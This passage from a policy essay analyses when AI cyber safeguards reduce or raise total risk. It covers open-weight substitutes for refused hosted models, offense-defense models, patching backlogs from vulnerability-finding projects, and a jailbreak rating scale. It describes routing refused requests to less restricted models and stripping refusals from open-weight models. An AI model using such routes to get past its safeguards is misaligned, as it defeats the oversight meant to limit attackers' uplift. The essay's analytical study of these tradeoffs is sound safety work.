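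But seeing an attacker's activity lets a provider help victims only if it acts in time. The hacktivist's stolen keys worked for a month, and Uren's hacker broke into 14 companies while the models raised ten flags. If those attackers had used private models, the providers would have lost records that did little for the victims at the time. The loss is larger when the provider would have caught the attacker early.

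Providers therefore have a reason not to refuse every suspicious request immediately. Refusing prompts the attacker to try something else, while silently flagging the request lets the provider keep watching. But letting an attack continue in order to watch it also helps the attacker, so silent monitoring makes most sense for early, low-risk steps such as looking up information about a target.

### Legitimate researchers switch too

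Security researchers have some of the same reasons as attackers to use open-weight models. Uren cites Niels Provos and Karsten Nohl as examples of researchers getting better at finding software flaws with these models, even though the models are less capable than the best hosted ones. Researchers may also choose open-weight models for reasons other than refusals, since these models can be cheaper and researchers may not want to send unpublished flaws to another company.

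The Talos essay does recommend switching because of refusals. It advises security teams to measure how often their model refuses, keep using a leading hosted model for most work, and set up software that sends refused requests to a less restricted model they control. With this setup, a refusal causes perhaps a few seconds' delay and some loss of quality. Without it, a team may have to find a substitute model during an attack, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

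Attackers and defenders who switch to open-weight models can choose from the same ones, so the models themselves give neither side an advantage. But an attacker chooses when to start and can spend weeks setting up a model first, while a defender may discover the need for one during an incident.

### How far behind are the substitutes?

AISI estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind on hacking, but the gap can vary widely between tasks. Uren cites an independent safety evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a model released in late January 2026, about two months after Opus 4.5. The evaluators found that Kimi "performs competitively on structured cyber security tasks" but was weaker at discovering and exploiting flaws. This suggests that the lag was about two months at most for routine work and longer for the harder work that providers worry about most.

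The same unevenness appears outside cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested several Claude and open-weight models on tasks of military interest, including working out where a photo was taken, estimating where people live from a week of their social media posts, and writing software to guide a simulated drone to a vehicle. The table compares Kimi K3, the newest open-weight model tested, with three Claude models.

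| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos: median error | 47 km | 181 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Photos: share placed within 1 km | 23.1% | 18.0% | 9.9% | 16.7% |
| Posts: median error | 20.9 km | 21.7 km | 31.3 km | 26.4 km |
| Drone: hits on a parked, highly visible vehicle | 53% | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Drone: hits across all nine settings | 10% | 20% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

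Anthropic says open-weight models typically fall between Sonnet and its Mythos-class models. The gap depends heavily on the task. With posts, Kimi K3's median error is only about a quarter larger than Mythos 5's. With the drone, Opus 5 hits more than 12 times as often across all settings. In a test of linking accounts that belong to the same person, Kimi K3 did about as well as the best models on easy and medium cases but fell behind on hard ones.

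An attacker who needs only routine help therefore loses little by switching to an open-weight model, but one who needs the hardest step done well may lose nearly all the help a hosted model would have given. These results come from simulations and constructed tests, and the models would probably rank somewhat differently in real use.

Open-weight models have also improved since then. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on December 3. Its weights had been public since November 4. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so the best measure of its danger is what it can do.

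### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of removing knowledge

Moonshot tried to limit that ability directly by removing cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training. Constantin reported that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

Removing the material cut the new model's gain over its predecessor from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth. The model still got much better at hacking, probably because general skill at programming and reasoning carries over. That would make it hard to keep a model good at software but poor at attacking it.

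The effect looks larger when measured as the shortfall from a perfect score, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 points. If the extra failures were mostly in the most dangerous tasks, the removal could matter more than the small drop in the score suggests. If they were spread evenly, an attacker could often get around them by retrying or doing a step by hand.

The removal also affects only Moonshot's model. An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro inadequate can try an open-weight model from a company that made no such removal, just as a user refused by one hosted model can try another.

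### How a safeguard buys time

If open-weight models reach an ability some months after hosted ones, a safeguard on the hosted models can delay attackers by about that long. Suppose a hosted model becomes able to find a new class of software flaw in January, and an open-weight model can do the same in June. A perfect safeguard on the hosted model would keep attackers from using the ability until June, five months later than they could without it.

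How much those months help depends on how defenders use them. Suppose the new ability would reveal 1,000 dangerous flaws in widely used software. If defenders can use the model freely and fix 150 flaws a month, only 250 will remain in June. If the safeguard also blocks most of the defenders, so that they fix only 50 a month, 750 will remain. The safeguard delays attackers equally in both cases, but in the second they find three times as many flaws once they get the ability.

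A safeguard rarely delays all attackers equally. Some get past it before any open-weight model matches the hosted one. Once one does, some attackers won't have the machines or skill to use it, and others won't look for it, much as many customers of seized DDoS-for-hire sites never tried a second one. The protection declines over time, but it may still stop some casual misusers long after experts have found a substitute.

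Developers can also shorten the lag by distilling a stronger model's answers. Anthropic treats unauthorized distillation of Claude as one of seven areas of harm in its September report, and one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. If classifiers block answers about hacking, developers can't copy them, so the safeguard that holds back attackers may also slow the development of the open-weight models they could switch to. The Kimi K3.1 Pro result suggests this effect is limited, because much of a model's hacking skill comes from training on other material.

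Uren considers keeping dangerous models from attackers "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on securing their own and companies' systems. He argues that the person who hacked 14 companies could now get the same level of automation from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that people can run locally. This is a judgment, not a test result, but it is reasonable for an attack that required no advanced skill. His conclusion about governments' priorities follows if restricting models delays attackers too briefly to be useful. If defenders can fix a substantial share of the flaws in four to seven months, the delay is worth having even though attackers will eventually catch up, and improving security is the best way to use it.

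### Measuring what a model adds

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, or bypasses of its safeguards, builds this idea into its scoring. The scale has four parts: capability gain, which is how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available; how many kinds of attack the bypass works for; how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack; and how easily an attacker could learn of it. A bypass with zero capability gain gets the lowest rating, however broad or easy it is. Under this rule, the Log4Shell bypass would have been rated serious in 2021 but is rated zero today, although the model's output is the same in both cases.

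Anthropic would give a bypass a lower score if the model listed 100 possible flaws and only two were real, because an attacker would need expertise to tell which two. By this standard, a substitute that produces many false leads hasn't fully caught up with a hosted model that produces few, even if both eventually find the same flaw.

Anthropic's policy on flaw-finding for Fable 5 also depends on what other widely available models can easily find, so the company has to keep testing those models and loosen its classifiers as they improve.

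"Widely available" also means different things to different attackers. A hosted model adds almost nothing for an expert who already runs an equally capable open-weight model, but it might greatly help a beginner who can't set one up. Anthropic's scale rates a bypass mainly by whether it helps experts, which is sensible if experts do most of the damage. Uren's hacker is a counterexample, since he broke into 14 companies by giving a model vague instructions and relying on it for most of the skill. A rule based only on what experts can already do would give too little weight to people like him.

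## Does AI help cyber attackers or defenders more?

The harm from a false block depends on what the blocked work would have prevented. Stopping a programmer from finding a flaw mostly wastes the programmer's time if no attacker would ever have noticed it, but is extremely harmful if attackers find the flaw a month later and use it against thousands of companies. Researchers use the term offense-defense balance for how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders.

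*Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, because they have too many different goals. The balance is easier to estimate for one task at one kind of organization, and a provider needs that narrower estimate to decide which requests to block.

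### What happens when both sides search harder

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) presents a simple model of the search for software flaws. The model counts zero-days, which are flaws that attackers know about but the software's developers and users do not.

Suppose a program contains 100 undiscovered flaws. Attackers find 30 of them. Defenders, searching separately, also find 30 and fix them. Since the two searches are unrelated, defenders will on average have found 30% of the attackers' 30 flaws, or nine. The attackers are left with 21 zero-days. In general, if there are N flaws, attackers find A and defenders find D, attackers can expect to keep

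A × (N − D) / N.

Suppose AI makes both sides equally better at searching. If each finds 50 flaws, attackers keep 25, more than before. If each finds 70, they are back to 21, and if each finds 90, they keep only nine. Attackers gain at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half the flaws, defenders have already fixed most of what attackers find. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the same pattern in ground warfare, where an attacker can exploit gaps in a thinly held border until the defender has enough troops to cover all of it.

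The formula also gives the harm done by a false block. Each additional flaw that defenders find and fix removes A/N zero-days on average, which is 0.1 when attackers have found 10 of the 100 flaws and 0.9 when they have found 90. Blocking the same defensive search therefore does more damage as attackers' tools improve.

The model assumes that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws and that nobody adds new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that diminishing returns don't change the basic pattern. New flaws are a bigger problem, because defenders gain the advantage in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. Lohn expects AI to increase the amount and complexity of the code that needs protecting.

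The most doubtful assumption today is that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they fix only a share f in time, attackers can still use A × (1 − f × D/N) of the flaws they found. When f is less than one half, better searching on both sides always helps attackers.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Zero-days left if defenders fix all they find | Zero-days left if they fix a third |
|---|---|---|
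| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 30 | 21 | 27 |
| 50 | 25 | 42 |
| 70 | 21 | 54 |
| 90 | 9 | 63 |
| 100 | 0 | 67 |

Blocking a search for security flaws does significant harm when attackers would probably have found the same flaw and somebody would have fixed it first. If either condition is not met, the block does much less harm.

### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

Older estimates put the overlap between attackers' and defenders' discoveries very low. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla's 2005 argument that searching for flaws does little for security because attackers seldom rediscover the flaws that defenders find. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports on a model presented by the security researcher Katie Moussouris, in which the two sides' discoveries overlapped by 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature software. On a simple reading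 of the lower figure, defenders would have to fix about 125 flaws to take one away from attackers.

AI seems to be leading different searchers to the same flaws more often. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that such overlap is growing as models improve, but gives no rate. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 1,654 duplicates among the 37,966 findings that Anthropic had listed by November, up from two duplicates in September. Anthropic updates the list in occasional large batches, so the jump probably reflects record-keeping more than a sudden change. The duplicates make up 4.4% of the list, but nobody has checked most of the other findings, so the real rate could be higher. VulnCheck describes one case in which the security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw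 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it.

These are mostly overlaps between defenders. But attackers who use the same models, or open-weight models a few months behind, should find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe anticipated that automated tools might make discoveries more alike, and their model implies that this favors defenders, because attackers can't use a flaw that defenders have also found and repaired. Greater overlap also makes false blocks more harmful. If the overlap rose from 0.8% to 20%, five fixes would protect as much as 125 did before.

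Because of this, Anthropic is shortening the time it gives software maintainers to fix the flaws it reports before it publishes them. From January 2027, they will have 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, down from 90. The 90-day period made sense when a flaw was likely to stay secret for months. Shorter deadlines put more pressure on maintainers, and Anthropic concedes that some flaws, such as those in critical infrastructure, can't always be fixed that quickly, so it will negotiate those deadlines separately.

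### Finding flaws has become easier than fixing them

The best evidence on how many flaws defenders fix comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic launched the project in April 2026 so that selected organizations could search important software for flaws with a model it had not released to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. Cloudflare, an internet services company, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of which were high or critical severity.

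The models quickly got better at finding flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025. With the newer Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser.

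Anthropic also searched for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's public count in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated it in November.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
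| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of reports patched doubled. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and they patched about three a day.

Some of the reports in the backlog don't describe real flaws. Outside security firms reviewed 1,862 of the 5,087 reports, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 without outside review because maintainers asked to get them directly. Even if all 629 patches fixed reviewed flaws, only about a third of those flaws would have a known patch, which is below the one-half threshold in the extended model. That share should rise as maintainers work through recent reports, and Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement.

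Flaws get fixed much faster when a company owns the code. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026), nearly 30 times the number of known open-source patches. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because an internal "issue" may be much less serious than a software flaw. A company can order its engineers to work on a repair, while volunteer maintainers have to find the time, and several asked Anthropic to slow down.

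VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes and calls the project's record a "staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, says the counts differ because 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's list, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a repair, even if they never replied to the report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and that neither figure covers what partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products.

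VulnCheck's criticism of the reports' quality is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine. In an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Checking bad reports leaves maintainers less time for real flaws. The volume of reports also led the curl project in October to start requiring people to file low- and medium-severity reports in public, where attackers can read them.

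VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but successful defense would also produce a low number, because attackers have less use for a flaw that defenders found and repaired first.

OpenAI has had similar success using GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, to find flaws. The company's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the model found more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker greater control of a machine, all in the kernel, or core, of one popular operating system. It also found three critical flaws in a popular database and at least five in a mobile operating system. OpenAI says it is working with partners to repair the flaws but doesn't report how many have patches.

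### Between a patch and its installation

A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. Attackers can also use it to find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses, cites a 2017 figure of about three weeks to develop a working exploit. AI can make this much faster. One customer told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't completed in weeks of occasional attempts.

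Meanwhile, organizations have more patches to install. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview finds. Users then have to install the patch.

The race between attackers and defenders became public with PHP2Shell, an October 2026 emergency involving PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP during audits with OpenAI and Google models. PHP released fixes on October 21. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation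 and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

Hosted models helped defenders find the flaws here. If safeguards had blocked those audits, attackers might have found the flaws first, and no patch would have existed when the attacks began. Quick patching may have prevented mass attacks, or the flaws may have been hard to exploit at scale. Large organizations could also restrict their sites for a few days and have staff install the patch, but a small business that hadn't touched its website in years would have done neither.

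Installing patches quickly also has risks. Lohn warns that an unreliable patch can cause the same damage it was supposed to prevent. If each patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage, a company that installs 10 in a month has about a 10% chance of at least one outage that month. If AI-assisted vulnerability discovery raises the number to 50, the chance rises to about 40%, unless testing improves too.

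A string of outages between November 11 and 17 drew attention to this problem. They affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) reports that the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to hurried patching of flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. One confirmed case doesn't show how common such outages are, but it gives administrators a reason to test patches before installing them, and attackers benefit from the delay.

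Lohn recommends funding for live patching, which repairs software without restarting it. He also wants funding, benchmarks and news coverage to reward AI developers more for reliability than for novel abilities. Defenders need reliability more because they may have to make thousands of small changes without breaking anything, whereas an attacker whose attempt fails can usually try again.

Some systems will never get a patch, because the manufacturer has closed or no longer supports the product. Finding vulnerabilities in these systems faster helps only attackers, unless the owners can disconnect or replace them.

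### Attackers need one way in

An organization has many possible points of entry, and an attacker needs only one. Suppose there are 50, each with a 2% chance of being open at a given time. The chance that at least one is open is 64%. Trying all 50 takes less effort with AI, so attackers are more likely to find the open one. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* centers its argument that AI amplifies attackers' advantages on this asymmetry, although it also predicts that defenders will find and repair flaws faster.

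Defenders can reduce the number of entry points. With 10 instead of 50, the chance that at least one is open falls to 18%. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes an Anthropic project that applied this idea to 25 open-source projects. The researcher Halvar Flake called reducing the code exposed to attack "the one thing that reliably works". Removing features is especially useful for organizations that are slow to patch, because a removed feature never needs another patch.

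In most attacks, an intruder who gets in still has to find valuable data and take it without being noticed. At this stage, the defender needs to detect the intruder only once. Lohn lists several advantages defenders have inside their own networks. They can slow suspicious connections, require a person to confirm dangerous actions and run large AI models on their own servers, while an intruder may have to use small models or limit data transfers to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders can also read their own source code and logs, which outsiders often can't. When the software is open source, attackers can read the code too, so defenders lose that part of the advantage.

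In May 2025, Lohn thought layered defenses looked promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers, but by December he was more worried. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarizes an essay in which he warns that large-scale attackers who adapt as they go could break down these defenses. Layers work partly by wearing attackers out, and an AI agent doesn't get tired. But delays, required confirmations and alarms still work against an agent if they are set up well.

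The Hugging Face intrusion provides some evidence for both views. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, which predicts an early advantage for attackers and a later one for defenders, credits the company's AI agents with detecting the intruders "almost instantly". That overstates the agents' speed, because the intruders had been active for several days before the company noticed. AI was more clearly useful for analyzing the logs afterwards.

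### Which organizations and tasks benefit

AI may help defenders more because repairs last. Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that patching a flaw denies it to attackers permanently, while a flaw attackers discover is useful to them only until someone patches it. This applies to browser makers, cloud companies and others that own their code, employ people to fix it and can update users automatically. It also applies to new software, because developers can remove flaws before anyone installs it. Aspen Digital looked at measures covering cyberspace as a whole and found signs that defenders may be gaining, especially in software security.

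The case that AI favors attackers is strongest for hospitals, small manufacturers and local governments. They depend on other companies' patches, often can't shut systems down to install them, and may have few security staff. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that attackers can adopt AI quickly while these organizations still defend themselves at human speed. The number of attackers may also grow. Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that AI lets people carry out attacks without first learning how. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) judged that AI had so far benefited defenders but that more autonomous systems could reverse this.

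Both cases can be right. A software company may find and repair a flaw that attackers would have used against everyone, and a hospital may still suffer because it installs the repair two months later. The discovery helped the hospital only if attackers would have found the flaw anyway.

Safeguards can't easily distinguish a hospital from a software company, but they can treat some tasks differently.

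| Task | Use to attackers | Use to defenders | When a false block costs most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Supplies new ways in | Allows repair before an attack | When attackers would soon find the flaw and the defender can fix it quickly |
| Developing exploits | Turns a known flaw into an attack | Proves that a flaw is real and how serious it is | When maintainers have more reports than they can check |
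| Responding to incidents | Little direct use | Shows what the intruder reached and which credentials to replace | While the intruder can still return |

A model can be better at one cybersecurity task than another. Opus 5, for example, is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. GPT-5.6-Cyber outperforms the more general GPT-5.6 Sol at developing exploits on ExploitGym but scores lower on OpenAI's test of finding flaws and writing reports. OpenAI attributes the lower score to shorter, less detailed reports, so it may not mean that GPT-5.6-Cyber is worse at finding flaws.

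Blocking exploit development restricts attackers more directly than blocking searches for flaws, especially when the user is examining source code that attackers can't get. But it also makes defenders' work harder. Cornelißen advises maintainers to ask for a working demonstration with every report, because without one the flaw is unconfirmed. If a safeguard lets a model list flaws but not demonstrate them, maintainers have to do more of the checking themselves, and Anthropic already describes human checking as the bottleneck.

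Of the three tasks, incident response is the one where AI help favors defenders most. The attacker already knows what happened, so explaining the intrusion adds little to what they can do, while the defender may urgently need that explanation. Small organizations also need outside help with this task more than with the other two. A local hospital will rarely search a program for new flaws, but it may have to read thousands of lines of logs overnight after an attack.

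## When does a safeguard raise total risk?

A safeguard raises total risk when the defensive work it blocks would have prevented more harm than the attacks it stops would have caused. Both amounts depend on how many people switch to a substitute model and how well it works for them. If defenders switch as readily as attackers and the substitute is equally useful to both, switching can't turn a useful safeguard into a harmful one, so showing that attackers will switch isn't enough to show that a safeguard raises risk.

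### An illustrative model

The simple model below puts attack and defense on the same scale. It is illustrative, because nobody has measured most of the quantities in it. (Its letters are unrelated to those in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula.)

- A is the yearly harm from attacks that would use a certain AI model if it had no safeguard.
- b is the share of that attack work that the safeguard blocks.
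- m is the share of the blocked attack work that moves to a substitute model.
- s is the quality of the substitute, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as the original).

If nobody switched, the safeguard would prevent A × b. But a share m of the blocked work continues on the substitute, where it does s times as much harm. The safeguard therefore prevents

A × b × (1 − m × s).

For defenders, let D be the harm they would prevent with the AI model, f the share of their work that the safeguard blocks, and n the share of that blocked work that moves to the substitute. By the same reasoning, the safeguard adds

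D × f × (1 − n × s).

Total risk rises when the harm added exceeds the harm prevented.

Suppose A = 100, b = 0.9, m = 0.9, D = 600, f = 0.05 and n = 0.5. D can be larger than A because defenders also use the AI model against attacks that involve another model or no AI.

| Case | Harm prevented | Harm added | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute (s = 0) | 90 | 30 | −60 |
| Substitute 80% as good (s = 0.8) | 25.2 | 18 | −7.2 |
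| Substitute equally good (s = 1) | 9 | 15 | +6 |
| Substitute equally good, and defenders switch as readily as attackers (n = 0.9) | 9 | 3 | −6 |

With these numbers, the safeguard raises total risk once s passes about 0.91. Attackers move 90% of their blocked work to the substitute and defenders move only half, so a better substitute restores most of what attackers lost but much less of what defenders lost.

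The last row shows what happens if both sides switch equally readily. When m = n, the safeguard reduces risk by

(A × b − D × f) × (1 − m × s).

The second factor can shrink the result to zero but can't make it negative, because displacement reduces the benefit and the harm in the same proportion.

A safeguard can therefore raise risk in two ways. It may block so much defensive work that D × f exceeds A × b, which raises risk even if nobody has an alternative. Or attackers may switch to a substitute much more readily than defenders do. In the example with an equally good substitute, the safeguard raises risk if less than 70% of the defenders' blocked work moves to it. Security teams that set up a fallback model in advance, as Hugging Face advises, increase n and so make the provider's safeguard less harmful.

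Percentages alone can be misleading. A safeguard that blocks 90% of attacks and 5% of defensive work still raises total risk if defenders would have prevented 50 times as much harm as attackers would have caused. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring increases in risk in absolute terms for the same reason. The same percentage increase means many more deaths when the cause is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks.

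### Whether to block a single request

The same reasoning gives a rule for one request. Let p be the probability that the request comes from an attacker, h the harm an attacker would do with the answer, and v the harm a defender would prevent with it. The provider should block the request when

p × h × (1 − m × s) > (1 − p) × v × (1 − n × s).

Suppose h is $100,000 and v is $1,000. With no substitute, the provider should block the request if p is above about 1%. If m is 0.9, n is 0.5 and the substitute is equally good, the threshold rises to almost 5%, because most attackers would get the answer anyway.

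The threshold is much higher when a defender urgently needs the answer. If v is $50,000 because the defender is responding to a break-in, the provider should block the request only if p is above 33% when there is no substitute, or above 71% when there is an equally good one.

Linder and colleagues propose a content-based framework that similarly aims to maximize defensive value while minimizing help to attackers. Its five properties roughly cover p, h and v, but not whether another model would answer the same request. A provider that used only these properties would therefore treat a request the same way even after every open-weight model could answer it.

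A single score for refusals can also hide a harmful tradeoff. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of dual-use cyber requests, scores refusal quality as the share of safe requests a model answers plus the share of risky ones it refuses, minus 1, which is b − f in the notation above. A classifier that blocks 90% of attacks and 5% of defensive work scores 0.85, and so does one that blocks 99% and 14%. But with the example's other numbers and s = 0.8, the first classifier reduces risk by 7.2 while the second raises it by 22.7. The score gives both kinds of error the same weight, although D in this example is six times A.

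### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a provider can stop attackers only by blocking them, so it omits the monitoring that the provider loses when they leave. In the example with s = 0.8, the safeguard has no net benefit if monitoring alone would have prevented 8% of the harm from the work the safeguard blocks. Monitoring doesn't always prevent that much. The hacktivist's stolen keys, for example, worked for a month. And attackers who switch to another hosted model may still face monitoring there.

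A safeguard prevents more harm when some attackers are inexperienced, because they seldom switch to a substitute. The formula can include them through a lower average m, but an estimate based on organized groups would miss them. Suppose inexperienced attackers (m = 0.1) cause 30 of the 100 units of harm and skilled attackers (m = 0.9) cause the other 70. Even if the substitute is equally good, the safeguard then prevents 30.6 units instead of 9, about twice the 15 it adds.

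Catastrophic attacks can have a similar effect if they depend on abilities that substitutes lack. Suppose half the harm comes from routine attacks, for which the substitute is equally good, and half from very difficult ones, for which s is only 0.3. The safeguard then prevents about 37 units. Averages may also be the wrong way to judge such attacks. A government might reasonably accept somewhat more ordinary ransomware in exchange for a lower chance of an attack from which the country couldn't recover.

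Defensive work also protects people other than the user. When a maintainer repairs a widely used library, everyone who installs the update is safer. Most of LoJack's benefit also went to people who hadn't bought it. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, by Ayres and Levitt, estimated that in high-crime areas one more transmitter benefited society by up to 15 times its cost. If a provider counted only the defenders' own losses and these were a tenth of the total, it would use D = 60 instead of 600. With an equally good substitute, it would then estimate that its safeguard adds 1.5 units of harm instead of 15, and would keep a safeguard that raises risk. However, another defender sometimes does the work that a safeguard blocked, so not every false block leaves a flaw unrepaired.

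Finally, some attacks never involve a model that the safeguard covers. They can come from self-directed systems, such as the agents that entered Hugging Face, or from states with their own models. These attacks increase D, because defenders have more harm to prevent, but they don't increase A. If they raised D from 600 to 900, the safeguard in the example with s = 0.8 would add 27 units and prevent 25.2, so it would raise total risk. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes a related danger, an "offensive overhang", in which tight restrictions leave defenders unprepared for an attacker who has stolen or built an advanced model.

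### How the result changes over time

The formula describes a single moment, but substitutes improve, so a safeguard can reduce risk over a whole year and still be kept too long. Suppose the best substitute has a quality of 0.6 for five months and then matches the original. The safeguard in the example reduces risk at a rate of 20.4 units a year for the first five months, then raises it at a rate of 6 units a year. Over the whole year it reduces risk by 5 units, but it would reduce risk by 8.5 units if the provider removed it after five months.

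*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes when a developer should release a model's weights. It treats the time each group needs to find an adequate substitute as random, and assumes that within each group, people who don't have one yet have a constant chance of finding one each month. Under this assumption, restricting a model gives sophisticated attackers more access over time than defenders if and only if attackers find substitutes at a faster rate.

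Commey's illustrative rates imply an average wait for a substitute of about 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. After one year, about 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders would have one. Releasing the model then would give new access to about 50% of defenders and 39% of attackers. Release still might not be better, because it would also help casual misusers, who usually have the least access to substitutes.

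Commey compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions and finds that controlled access through a provider is the best policy in 18.3% of them. That share varies much more with the amount of casual misuse than with how quickly attackers find substitutes. It rises from 2.5% when casual misuse is low to 38.2% when it is high, and falls from 25.3% when attackers find substitutes slowly to 12.9% when they find them quickly. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the assumptions. Controlled access is best in 32.3% of the combinations with wider ranges and 7.7% with narrower ones.

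Commey also shows why a safeguard can be worthwhile even if experts can remove it. Default refusals in an open-weight model may deter enough casual misuse to outweigh the trouble they cause legitimate users. But restricting a model gains nothing against a state that already has an equally good one, and it reduces the model's defensive value. Other benefits, such as less casual misuse, would have to justify the restriction.

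Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model the contest between an attacker and a defender. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. Each side's AI model determines that side's chance of completing a step in a given week.

In this model, the gap in capability between attacker and defender matters more than how capable they both are. When both sides move from GPT-4o to the much stronger Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's overall result barely improves, from −13.79 to −13.22. If only the defender gets Mythos Preview while the attacker keeps the previous AI model, the defender's result improves to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26.

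Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula seems to contradict this, since it predicts that defenders eventually gain when both sides get better at finding flaws. But their basic formula assumes that defenders immediately repair every flaw they find, whereas Landolt and colleagues assume that users need about nine weeks to install a patch, however good the AI is. Faster installation would help defenders benefit from better models.

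The direction of Landolt and colleagues' result is more reliable than its size. They estimated the success rates by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts who judged each model from its test results, and they could include at most three flaws at a time. They also left safeguards for future work, but their result suggests that a safeguard that weakens attackers can still make defenders worse off if it weakens defenders more.

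### Marginal risk and its critics

The best-known framework for judging the effect of substitutes comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask how much an open-weight model adds to the risk from closed models and older technology. An analyst works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
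2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. In their own analysis of automated flaw-finding, they judged the added risk low, partly because attackers already had other tools and partly because they knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open-weight model. That judgment is now out of date because leading open-weight models are only months behind hosted models that have found thousands of flaws.

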